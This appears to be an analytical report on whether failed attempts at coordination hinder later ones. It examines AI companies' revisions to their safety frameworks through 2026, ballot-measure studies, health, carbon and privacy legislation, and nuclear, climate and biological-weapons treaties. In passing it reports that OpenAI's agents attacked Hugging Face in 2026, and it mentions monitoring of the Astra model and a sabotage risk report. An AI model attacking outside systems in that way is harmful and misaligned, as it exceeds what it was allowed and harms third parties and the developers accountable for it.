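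- **Cost.** The safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to pause.

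This is the closest thing in the companies' documents to the claim that failure makes later coordination harder. Anthropic tried to bring about joint action by setting an example, failed, and then promised less. Yet most of the obstacles it lists would exist even if it had promised nothing in 2023. Tests of biological risk would still be ambiguous, Washington would still care about competitiveness, and the security level would still be out of reach. Anthropic learned about these obstacles through the failed attempt, but the attempt probably didn't create them.

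### Later versions and Google DeepMind

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. According to its change notes (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1 made explicit that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit, even when the policy doesn't require it. This only permits a pause, so it doesn't restore the old promise. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt mainly with outside review and the threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

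Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 8 July, repeats the passage on collective action almost word for word. But it changes when the promises to delay can apply, because they cover only "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, that meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic now counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled, for reasons that plausibly include automated research, relative to the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. That baseline seems higher than the 2018 to 2024 average, although the new test about replacing researchers adds a second way to reach the threshold. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

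Google DeepMind linked its Frontier Safety Framework to rivals' behavior before OpenAI did so, and before Anthropic did so in the main text of its own policy. In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model came close to a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready, it would pause further development or deployment or take other precautions. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. In a third version, in September 2025, it extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company. Google DeepMind attached no conditions to the February warning like those in OpenAI's clause, and it didn't promise, as Anthropic later did, to delay if its rivals were careful.

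Anthropic broadened its footnote in October 2024, Google DeepMind published its warning four months later, and OpenAI followed two months after that. The companies do read each other's policies. OpenAI, for example, cites Anthropic's policy as the parallel for the safety reports OpenAI introduced in 2025. So one exception may have encouraged the next, but three companies facing the same competition could also have reached the same conclusion separately.

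### Was it a broken promise?

The critics' case rests on how Anthropic presented the old policy. Its opening lines described the policy as a public commitment, while the exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment to pause was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way. A promise to pause is worth having only if the company can't drop it when pausing becomes expensive. On this view, Anthropic benefited from the commitment's effect on its reputation for two years, then dropped the commitment before it had to bear the expense of pausing.

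In its defence, Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy, and it announced the change openly and kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but came to accept it, because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will follow. If Anthropic had kept the promise and later used the exception, it would have had a reason to play down the risks of its own models. They also think that the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger of its models every three to six months, partly make up for the loss.

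Anthropic followed the wording of its policy but broke the promise most readers thought it had made. The readers' understanding matters more for later coordination, because trust depends on it. Williams and Freund say that some people now doubt Anthropic's other commitments. They were less troubled themselves, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. People who had expected little from the 2023 letter were likewise less disappointed.

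They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The next big revision OpenAI announced, in August 2026, strengthened its policy instead. But it came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it is poor evidence of how companies respond to Anthropic when nothing has gone wrong.

Trust may be lower than if Anthropic had never promised to pause, but eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to its policy. Williams and Freund trace parts of the regulation in California, New York and the European Union to these frameworks, and negotiators in 2026 can build on those laws. Even someone who thinks Anthropic broke its word could reasonably conclude that the attempt made coordination easier overall.

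### Why the documents can't settle it

A company that had honestly concluded that pausing alone is dangerous would write about collective action problems and irresponsible rivals, and so would a company that wanted to keep selling its models and had talked itself into the same conclusion. If both would write nearly the same document, we can learn almost nothing from it about which kind of company wrote it.

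Leaked emails can expose a lie, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal a rationalisation, because people who rationalise believe their reasons and would give the same ones in private. A convenient reason for dropping a commitment can also be correct.

A company that dropped its promise because of what its rivals were doing should be willing to restore it under a later agreement that verifiably binds those rivals, but a company that was rationalising will probably find another reason to refuse.

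A company's actions can be informative where its documents aren't. Suppose we start with even odds that a company's stated reason is its real one. If it is, there is an 80% chance that the company will accept a costly delay when its own policy calls for one. If it isn't, the chance is 30%. If the company then delays, we should raise our estimate that the stated reason is real to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If it carries on regardless, we should lower the estimate to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or about 22%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why one costly decision can be better evidence than many pages of explanation. A delay is stronger evidence if nobody was forcing the company to accept it, since a company under threat from regulators might delay whether or not its stated reason was real.

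### Does the company act when its condition is met?

OpenAI faced such a decision in August 2026. Its framework required it to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra, an unreleased model. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

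On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

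OpenAI did slow down, and it did not cite a rival as a reason to do less in any of the three announcements. That counts in its favour, with some reservations. It paused just part of the work on Astra, which satisfies the rule only if the new security requirements amounted to the safeguards the framework called for. OpenAI wrote those requirements itself and decided when it had met them. The two-week stop also followed the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI might have stopped even without a framework. The company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on 18 August.

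None of this tests the adjustment clause. A test would require a rival to release a comparable model with weaker safeguards, and OpenAI to decide whether to weaken its own and admit doing so.

Anthropic has a mixed record of keeping its commitments. In May 2025 it put stronger safeguards into use, as its policy required, although it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold. It published a Risk Report in August 2026, and according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed a goal for testing its own safeguards almost three months early. But Anthropic chose that goal and graded the result itself, and publishing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run. Its voluntary delays in November 2026 are better evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices, though they don't show what it would do when version 3.4 of its policy required a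 delay.

### Other tests

A reason that a company gave before it became convenient is less likely to be a rationalisation. Anthropic partly passes this test because its policy had some exception for reckless rivals from the beginning, but it widened the exception as its models became more capable. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the requirement attached to that threshold. The timing looks suspicious, but an honest company would also discover that it can't meet a requirement as the threshold approaches. Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model, even though it could have avoided doing so by relying on its finding that the model was below the threshold.

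Smaller changes show the same ambiguity. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had completed a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it put the stronger safeguards into use, it narrowed the kinds of insider that its security standard had to protect against. Each change may have been sensible, but a policy that is repeatedly loosened just as it starts to constrain the company deserves more suspicion than any single revision does.

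**Does the company support the remedy its reason implies?** A company that can't pause because its rivals won't should want rules that bind everyone. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what this reasoning implies. By November, Amodei had published principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought a leaked draft bill from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. This test is hard to score because a company can sincerely want regulation and also want it to be mild.

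One way to test the collective action argument is to see whether people with nothing to gain from it accept it. Di Tella and colleagues made a similar comparison, between people with more and less to gain from the same belief. If only employees and investors found the argument convincing, we would have good reason to suspect their motives. Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, largely accept it despite their first reaction. Other outsiders object to where the argument has led, which they could do while still agreeing that a lone pause would fail. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

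**Do beliefs change when a company drops a commitment?** A researcher could apply Laurin's method inside a company by asking staff how useful a pause would be, shortly before and shortly after the company drops a commitment. The facts about rivals would hardly change in a few days, so a sudden fall in support would suggest rationalisation. Support might also fall because staff defer to managers who know more than they do. Asking the same questions at a rival company that had changed nothing would at least rule out the effect of news that reached everybody. This is the hardest of the tests to arrange, perhaps because a company would have to agree to the survey before announcing its decision.

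## Domestic regulation after failed bills and ballots

American voters have narrowly rejected hundreds of state ballot measures since 1900. Because luck decided many of those defeats, they are unusually good evidence of how political failure affects later attempts. In *Persistence in Policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected to see which were in force decades later.

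### Measures that barely passed and barely failed

A measure that wins 70% of the vote is more likely to be law in thirty years than one that wins 30%, but that may be mostly because people like it better, rather than because it passed. A measure that wins 50.5% is hardly more popular than one that wins 49.5%, but only the first becomes law, and bad weather or an exciting race for governor could have reversed either result. If narrowly passed and narrowly failed measures differ a lot decades later, the vote is probably the cause. This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, deals with the selection problem without measuring how hard each measure was to pass.

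In *How long do policy changes matter*, Freitas-Groff studied votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Most of the failed measures that eventually became law did so in the first few years or decades. In 2023 he gave the example of income tax, which Oregon had and neighbouring Washington did not, apparently because of choices made nearly a century earlier.

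These figures compare measures that failed with measures that passed. Of every 100 measures that barely fail, nearly 40 become law anyway. To tell whether the failed votes did harm, we would need to know how many of the same 100 would have become law if they had never been on the ballot. If that number is 50, losing did harm, but if it is 20, losing was better than never trying. Election returns can't supply the number because they cover only measures that reached the ballot.

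People who lose often try again, and some of them win, which narrows the gap to 40 points. After adjusting for this, Freitas-Groff indirectly estimates that a successful campaign has an effect of around 60 points compared with no campaign. But the adjustment assumes that winning makes the same difference on the first try as on any later one. That assumption would probably be false if each defeat made the next attempt harder, so we can't use the estimate to test whether defeats have that effect. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) describes a similar problem with local spending votes, where the later gap between places that narrowly approved spending and places that narrowly rejected it also reflects whatever voters approved in between.

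Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums. In Congress, though, failed policies often passed later in a weaker form. Something similar happened in California, where the governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Freitas-Groff suspects that a defeat has less lasting effect when a policy leaves more room for negotiation. Testing rules and reporting duties leave such room because they are easy to adjust, while a pause in AI development is hard to weaken.

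### Trying again

If persistence depends on whether advocates return, it matters a lot whether losing discourages them. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied 1,640 referendums that 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012 on paying to preserve open land. Like Freitas-Groff, they compared narrow defeats with narrow victories. The two groups of municipalities had similar incomes, education and housing, and the study found no sign that anyone had manipulated the close results.

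Towns that narrowly rejected a measure to preserve land held, on average, about 0.47 more referendums on the issue within five years than towns that narrowly approved one, and passed about 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the towns tried again after failing and that over a quarter later passed a measure. Most of the difference in the number of referendums appeared within the first year.

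A town that has won funding has less reason to ask again, so these results don't show that losing makes advocates more determined. But they do make it hard to believe that a narrow defeat usually ends a campaign. Still, towns that lost their first vote never caught up, on average, with the conservation funding of those that won, partly because most of them didn't pass a later measure.

Towns that had lost also asked for about 40% less money per resident next time than towns that had won. This difference shrank when Gill and colleagues looked only at fairly close votes. They think it came mainly from towns with a strong preference for open land, rather than from advocates trimming their requests after a narrow defeat. When advocates did revise a proposal, voters seemed to respond well.

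All of this concerns near misses. Gill and colleagues expected advocates who lose by a wide margin to give up or pursue their cause elsewhere. The 2023 pause letter was far from succeeding, so its organisers had less reason to think that another attempt would be enough.

### Why the results last

A failure to revisit trivial laws does not seem to explain Freitas-Groff's result. Neither his ratings of each policy's importance nor official forecasts of its effect on public finances predicted how long the outcome lasted. Obsolete laws didn't explain the result either, because leaving them out made the effect of winning larger. The pattern was much the same for different subjects and political leanings. He also found no evidence that people changed their minds once a policy had passed, or that policies built up their own support.

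The best explanation is that people stop paying attention. Advocates usually get a measure onto the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and the result stands, whether the measure passed or failed, because few people care enough to reopen the question. This gives small groups of advocates a lot of power, since the outcome depends on whether they decide to try again.

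If this is right, the next attempt may be harder after a defeat but not because of it, since interest would have fallen anyway. Something similar could happen after an alarming AI incident. If politicians propose a treaty while people are worried and the talks fail, support for a treaty may be lower a year later. People may blame the failed talks for the drop, but support might have fallen just as fast if no talks had been held.

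Freitas-Groff also found that results didn't last as long for policies that affected many people or had received a lot of news coverage. AI was one of the most discussed subjects in politics in 2026, so a failed proposal about it should be easier to revive than an obscure measure on county bonds. But his study measures revival in years and decades, and a delay that hardly matters for an income tax could span several generations of AI models.

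### Policy feedback and backlash

Political scientists have often found policy feedback, in which a policy creates its own support, although the close-votes data did not show it. The standard example is Social Security, the US public pension. It gave older people more money and free time, both of which help people take part in politics, and a large lobby for retired people grew alongside it. The officials who ran the programme also pressed for more generous pensions, and later for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. If the pension bill had failed in 1935, the programme would have had no recipients or officials to defend it.

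However, adopted policies don't always gather support. *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* notes that some never take hold and others unravel. Jacobs and Weaver (2015), in *When Policies Undo Themselves*, call this self-undermining feedback. It can start when a policy imposes losses that organised groups hadn't expected, when politicians play on voters' fear of losing what they have, or when new alternatives appear. Pensions for American Civil War veterans had both reinforcing and undermining effects. They created a powerful veterans' lobby that helped to expand them, but politicians also used them to reward supporters, and distaste for this patronage weakened support for a general system of old-age pensions.

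Patashnik likewise notes in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that policies sometimes generate their own backlash. In the early 1970s, for instance, the US government introduced a rule under which many new cars wouldn't start until people in the front seats had buckled their belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress abolished it in 1974. An AI law that irritated companies and users as much might hurt the next proposal's chances more than the law's defeat would have.

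Opponents who organise against a bill can also stay organised after it fails, which is probably the most direct way for a failed bill to damage a later one. But they have to keep paying for a lobby while there is no bill to oppose.

### US health reform

In September 1993 President Bill Clinton asked Congress to guarantee health insurance to every American. His plan would have required employers to contribute to their workers' insurance and moved most people into new regional purchasing bodies. Insurers and small-business groups campaigned against it, and majority support for the plan turned into majority opposition. Democratic leaders gave up in September 1994 without a floor vote in either chamber. Two months later Republicans won control of Congress. No president tried anything as ambitious until Barack Obama, who signed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010.

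The defeat of Clinton's health plan explains at most part of the sixteen-year delay. Democrats did not hold the presidency and both chambers again until January 2009, and they began work on health reform within months. Most of the years in between would have been unpromising for reform even if Clinton had never proposed anything. His failure may have contributed to the Democrats' losses in 1994, and so helped end the chance for reform, but a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Meanwhile, the number of Americans without insurance grew from about 40 million to about 50 million, a background trend that strengthened the case for reform.

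The defeat of Clinton's health plan didn't stop smaller laws. In 1997 a Republican Congress created a programme to insure children in families with modest incomes. During the 1993 debate, several Republican senators had proposed requiring individuals to buy insurance, as an alternative to Clinton's employer mandate. Massachusetts adopted such a requirement in 2006, together with subsidies, and the Affordable Care Act copied much of the Massachusetts scheme. Obama's administration had also studied Clinton's defeat, and it left most of the drafting to Congress, made early deals with drug companies and hospitals, and promised people that they could keep the insurance they had.

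That promise was necessary because by 1993 most working-age Americans had insurance through a job, so a plan to replace it threatened millions of people who were fairly content. President Harry Truman had proposed national health insurance in 1945, but Congress never passed it. Meanwhile, employers were insuring their workers, and the share of Americans with private health insurance rose from about a tenth in 1940 to about half in 1950. The political scientist Jacob Hacker argued in *The Divided Welfare State* (2002) that widespread private benefits shape later politics in much the same way as public programmes do. Workers come to expect them, and employers and insurers organise around them.

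The Affordable Care Act left employer insurance in place and filled the gaps around it. It expanded Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and set up subsidised markets for people who had to buy their own insurance. Hacker had helped develop the idea of a "public option", a government insurance plan that would compete with private ones, but the Senate removed even that from the bill.

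Hacker's account gives the best historical example of entrenchment after a failure, but the process began before Truman made the proposal that was defeated. During the Second World War the government controlled wages but allowed employers to offer health benefits, which many firms used to attract workers. Employer insurance could spread as long as there was no public scheme, and there would have been none if Truman had never proposed it. The defeat did have some effect on the unions, which pushed harder for private benefits as their hopes of a public programme faded.

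The 1994 failure therefore probably had little effect on the long-run odds of some major law passing, and it accounts for only part of the delay. Reformers learned from it to disturb existing insurance less. Decades without a public scheme affected the law's form more, because they made a single national insurer much harder to introduce. AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks may play a similar role to employer insurance, since legislators who act late will find it easier to build on them than to replace them.

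Even the Affordable Care Act took years to become secure. *When and how new policy creates new politics*, a study of the law's effects on public opinion, starts from the expectation that taxes and restrictions, like benefits, create political feedback, and that distrust of government may weaken it. For most of the law's first six years, more Americans disliked it than liked it. In 2017, when millions of people already had insurance they could lose, Republicans came within one Senate vote of advancing a partial repeal.

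### Carbon pricing in Washington State

Voters in Washington State twice rejected a price on carbon emissions, but the state had one within five years of the second vote.

| Year | Proposal | Where the money would go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A carbon tax | Cuts in other taxes | About 59% of voters against |
| 2018 | A carbon fee | Clean energy and other environmental projects | About 57% of voters against |
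| 2021 | A limit on emissions, with permits that companies can trade | Climate, transport and related projects | The legislature passed it |
| 2024 | Repeal of the 2021 law | Nowhere, since the revenue would end | About 62% of voters against |

The design changed after each defeat. Many economists liked the proposed 2016 tax because it would have returned the money through tax cuts, but that feature split the environmental movement because several green, labour and racial-justice groups wanted revenue for clean energy and for the communities that pollution had hurt most. The 2018 measure included this funding, and oil companies then spent about $30 million to defeat it. The 2021 law kept the spending but gave free permits to industries that faced competition from outside the state. BP supported the 2021 law, after paying for much of the campaign against the 2018 fee.

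Advocates also stopped asking the voters. They could do so because Democrats had won control of the state senate in a 2017 special election and increased their majority a year later, which would have helped a carbon bill even without the earlier referendums. So the defeats changed the form of the policy and probably how it was passed. They delayed it by a few years at most, counting from 2016, and there is no sign that they made it less likely that some law would pass. Neither vote was close enough to be in Freitas-Groff's sample, which suggests that even a clear defeat needn't be final.

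The 2024 result is harder to interpret. Only 41% of voters supported adopting the tax in 2016, but 62% voted to keep the law eight years later. Metro Atlanta CEO's *Systematic Study of Policy Experiences Can Improve Policy Adoption* (2024) describes research by the economist Stefano Carattini and coauthors, which suggests that living with a policy can change people's beliefs about it and increase their support. That would fit Washington, where the permits had by then raised more than $2 billion for public projects. But the two votes were on different measures and had different electorates.

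Voters also tend to prefer whatever is already in place. This preference helped opponents of carbon pricing in 2016 and 2018 and supporters in 2024, so the result could have swung a long way without voters changing their minds about the climate. Advocates would have faced the same preference in 2018 whether or not they had lost in 2016.

### Federal privacy law

At the start of 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on how companies may use personal data, despite repeated attempts to pass one. Congress probably came closest in July 2022, when a House committee approved a bipartisan bill by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it. Californian politicians objected that it would override their state's stronger law, and the chair of the responsible Senate committee also opposed it. Another bipartisan draft failed in 2024.

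A new proposal, the SECURE Data Act, had reached a House subcommittee hearing by June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), it would let people delete their data, correct it, and opt out of its sale or its use in targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. A working group of House Republicans wrote it, and the group's leader said one aim was a bill that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans", a much narrower ambition than the 2022 coalition's. Even so, two Republicans at the hearing had doubts about how the bill's consent rules would work.

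The bill is also weaker in some respects. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the subcommittee that it limits data collection less than earlier bipartisan bills did, because companies could keep collecting data for any purpose they disclosed. The bill would not let individuals sue. Frank Pallone, the leading Democrat on the full committee and a sponsor of the 2022 bill, objected that this one would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and end Californians' right to have every data broker delete their records in one step.

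While Congress failed to agree, states passed their own comprehensive privacy laws. Five states had one when the House committee voted in 2022, and Roll Call put the number at 22 in June 2026. That month, a Pennsylvania Senate committee unanimously approved a privacy bill that the state's House had already passed, as Altoona Mirror's *Consumer privacy bill edges closer to governor’s desk* (2026) reported.

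Each new state law adds an obstacle to passing a federal one, because overriding the states would take protections away from people in more places, and their representatives notice. But it also gives companies that operate nationally more rules to follow, and so a stronger reason to want a single standard. At the June hearing, the subcommittee's Republican chair called the existing patchwork of state laws confusing for businesses. Supporters presented the bill as an extension of the state laws, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

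Of the cases here, this one looks most like a failure that made later agreement harder, but it has the same weakness as the employer insurance case. The states were responding to the lack of a federal law, and would have had as much reason to act if Congress had never debated one. California passed the first of the state laws in 2018, under pressure from a campaign that was ready to put a stricter measure on the ballot. No comprehensive federal bill had come close to passing by then.

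Failure has changed the form of the federal proposals more visibly than their odds of passing. It has also delayed a federal law by at least four years, counting from 2022, although the dispute over state law already existed when the 2022 bill failed. Repeated defeat evidently hasn't persuaded legislators to stop trying. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), from Captain Compliance, a company in the privacy business, counted 49 bills in Congress by September.

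Some lawmakers have turned to children's data, where agreement is easier. In June, leading House members announced a deal on children's online safety that included provisions on privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). On 1 September, a House subcommittee set aside a proposed social media ban for children and instead advanced a Republican bill on consent for data use, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). A narrow law like this might build trust for a general one, or it might satisfy enough voters to remove the pressure for a general law.

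## International agreements after failed negotiations

A treaty binds only the governments that accept it, whereas a legislature can pass a law over the objections of nearly half its members. One unwilling great power can hold up an arms agreement for decades, whether or not anyone has tried to negotiate one before. An AI agreement between states would have the same problem, so treaties are in this respect a closer comparison than legislation or public votes.

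In each of the six cases here, governments negotiated seriously and failed, and the problem stayed on the international agenda. The cases include both recoveries and dead ends, because only one kind would not show how failure affects later coordination. The selection still slightly favours recoveries, because a failure that made everybody stop discussing a problem would be hard to find now, though it would be the best possible evidence that failure does harm. The time between a failure and the next agreement is usually an upper limit on the delay the failure caused, because some of that delay would have happened anyway.

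### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and inspect the rest. The idea came from a US government report earlier that year, which argued that inspectors could never reliably police national plants, because the same plant can make material for a power station or a bomb. If no country was allowed such a plant, building one would itself be a warning. Baruch added that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

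The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order: a ban on the bombs first and controls later. It also refused to give up its veto, and expected the Americans and their allies to outvote it in the new authority. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the offer as intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" of later American disarmament. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

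The arms build-up that followed made the plan unworkable. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and more than 25,000 in 1962, when the Soviet Union had over 3,000. In 1946, inspectors could in principle have accounted for nearly all the bomb material in the world. In 1955, the Soviet government admitted in its disarmament proposal that a country could hide weapons from any inspection. Model weights raise a similar problem once they have been copied, because no inspector can prove that every copy has been deleted.

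The failed proposal is hard to blame for the build-up, though. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the two countries would almost certainly have armed themselves without any proposal. An agreement might have prevented the arms race, but that doesn't mean the failed attempt made it worse.

### From Cuba to the test ban

American, Soviet and British negotiators began talks on a narrower subject, nuclear testing, in 1958. All three countries stopped testing during the talks until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. That October the Soviet Union and the United States came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

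On 19 December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that he would drop his absolute opposition to inspections and allow two or three. The Americans wanted more, and the two governments never agreed on a number. Instead they left underground tests out of the ban. From a distance, an underground explosion can look like an earthquake, while explosions in the air, in space or under water are much easier to recognise. The narrower ban therefore didn't need the inspection visits that worried Moscow, as JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The negotiators reached agreement in July 1963 after 12 days.

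The Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to agree to a partial ban on nuclear tests. The United States and Britain had already proposed much the same ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, but the Soviet Union had rejected it. All three countries signed the treaty within a year of that proposal. Public fear of fallout and the Soviet quarrel with China also helped bring about the agreement.

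The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty came 17 years after the Baruch Plan and did far less than the plan had proposed. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground and carried out more than twice as many after 1963 as before. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 40,000 weapons. PBS's *Cold War turning point* notes that Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to reduce the risk of war but still could not achieve a ban on all tests.

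International ownership never came back as a general system. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments set up in 1957, inspects national plants instead of owning them. In 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed putting plants that can make bomb material under multinational control. Countries with such plants didn't hand them over, and the most visible result was a small reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which the agency has owned since 2019. By 2003 national nuclear industries had workers, customers and military value to protect. These interests became entrenched because no international authority existed, and the same would have happened if the Baruch negotiations had never taken place.

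Some of the Baruch Plan's ideas survived. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, counts modern nuclear safeguards as part of the plan's legacy. Later officials and scholars have mostly cited the plan's failure as something to learn from. In 1972, a foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* recommended studying the reasons for the failure before SALT II, the next talks on limiting nuclear missiles. Joshua Williams (2005) argued that people trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could also learn from it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviewed the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other dangerous technologies. None of these works treats the failure as a reason to give up, but people who had given up would have been unlikely to write them.

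### Climate: from Copenhagen to Paris

In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, governments negotiated a binding emissions limit for each rich country. The United States never ratified the protocol, and developing countries such as China and India had no limits under it. Governments set a December 2009 conference in Copenhagen as the deadline for agreeing on what should come next.

World leaders arrived at the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen without a text that everyone could accept. On the last night, President Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled on a short accord. A handful of countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected, so the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it. The accord recognised the aim of keeping global warming below 2°C and promised money to poorer countries. But it had no binding targets, and the leaders had removed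 a goal of halving world emissions by 2050.

Christiana Figueres took over the UN's climate secretariat a few months later. At her first press conference, a journalist asked whether a global agreement would ever be possible, and she answered, "Not in my lifetime." The last failure had convinced the official responsible for bringing about an agreement that there wouldn't be one. Five years later, she helped to bring about the Paris Agreement.

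Under the Paris Agreement of December 2015, each country writes its own climate pledge rather than negotiating its target with other governments. It reports on its progress and submits a new pledge every five years, which should go further than the last. Countries are legally bound to submit pledges but not to meet them. On the final day of the talks, American officials found that the text said rich countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies. They insisted on "should" because a binding duty might have required a vote in the Senate.

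The pledges drew on earlier proposals. Australia had proposed national schedules of commitments before Copenhagen, and the failed Copenhagen accord had asked countries to list their own targets. About 140 countries backed the accord, and a year later the next conference formally adopted most of its contents. The French hosts of the Paris conference also learned from Copenhagen. They invited presidents and prime ministers to the opening to instruct their negotiators, rather than leaving the leaders to write a text on the last night.

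The price of solar panels also fell by about three-quarters between 2009 and 2015, which made it cheaper to cut emissions. In November 2014, the United States and China announced their emissions targets together, which eased a dispute dating back to Kyoto over which countries had to act. The negotiations reopened because governments had set another deadline, not because of a sudden disaster.

Critics can fairly say that governments reached the Paris Agreement by asking less of one another. Estimates of the warming that the first pledges would allow ranged from about 2.7°C to 3.5°C, well above the agreement's goal. Governments can also rewrite their own pledges, a weakness shared by AI developers' safety frameworks, and the United States has left the agreement twice.

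Governments probably never had the option of a binding treaty with strict targets for everyone. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also committing developing countries. China would not accept binding limits in 2009. Canada had a binding target under Kyoto but was far from meeting it in 2011, when it announced that it would leave. These obstacles existed before the failure at Copenhagen exposed them. The main harm from that failure was delay, since the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than a tenth higher in 2015 than in 2009, though a pledge system adopted in 2009 would have prevented only some of that growth.

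### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits to them. On 25 July 2001, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, ended the attempt. He said the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The Arms Control Association reported that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". The United States also rejected further efforts to negotiate such an agreement, which Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called a "double rejection".

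The talks might have collapsed even without Mahley's speech. Some specialists thought other governments were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the convention, and that the United States and its allies would have had to give in or walk away.

Meetings of experts resumed in Geneva in 2003. In The Scientist's *Beefing up the Bio Weapons Convention*, a UN official called the process "a long, sad story." The new meetings covered easier subjects, such as national laws and laboratory security, but not verification. In December 2009 the Obama administration, which was much keener on arms control than its predecessor, reviewed the earlier effort and declined to revive it because it had concluded that a protocol could not provide meaningful verification. This suggests that the refusal came more from a lasting American objection to the whole approach than from discouragement at having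 failed once.

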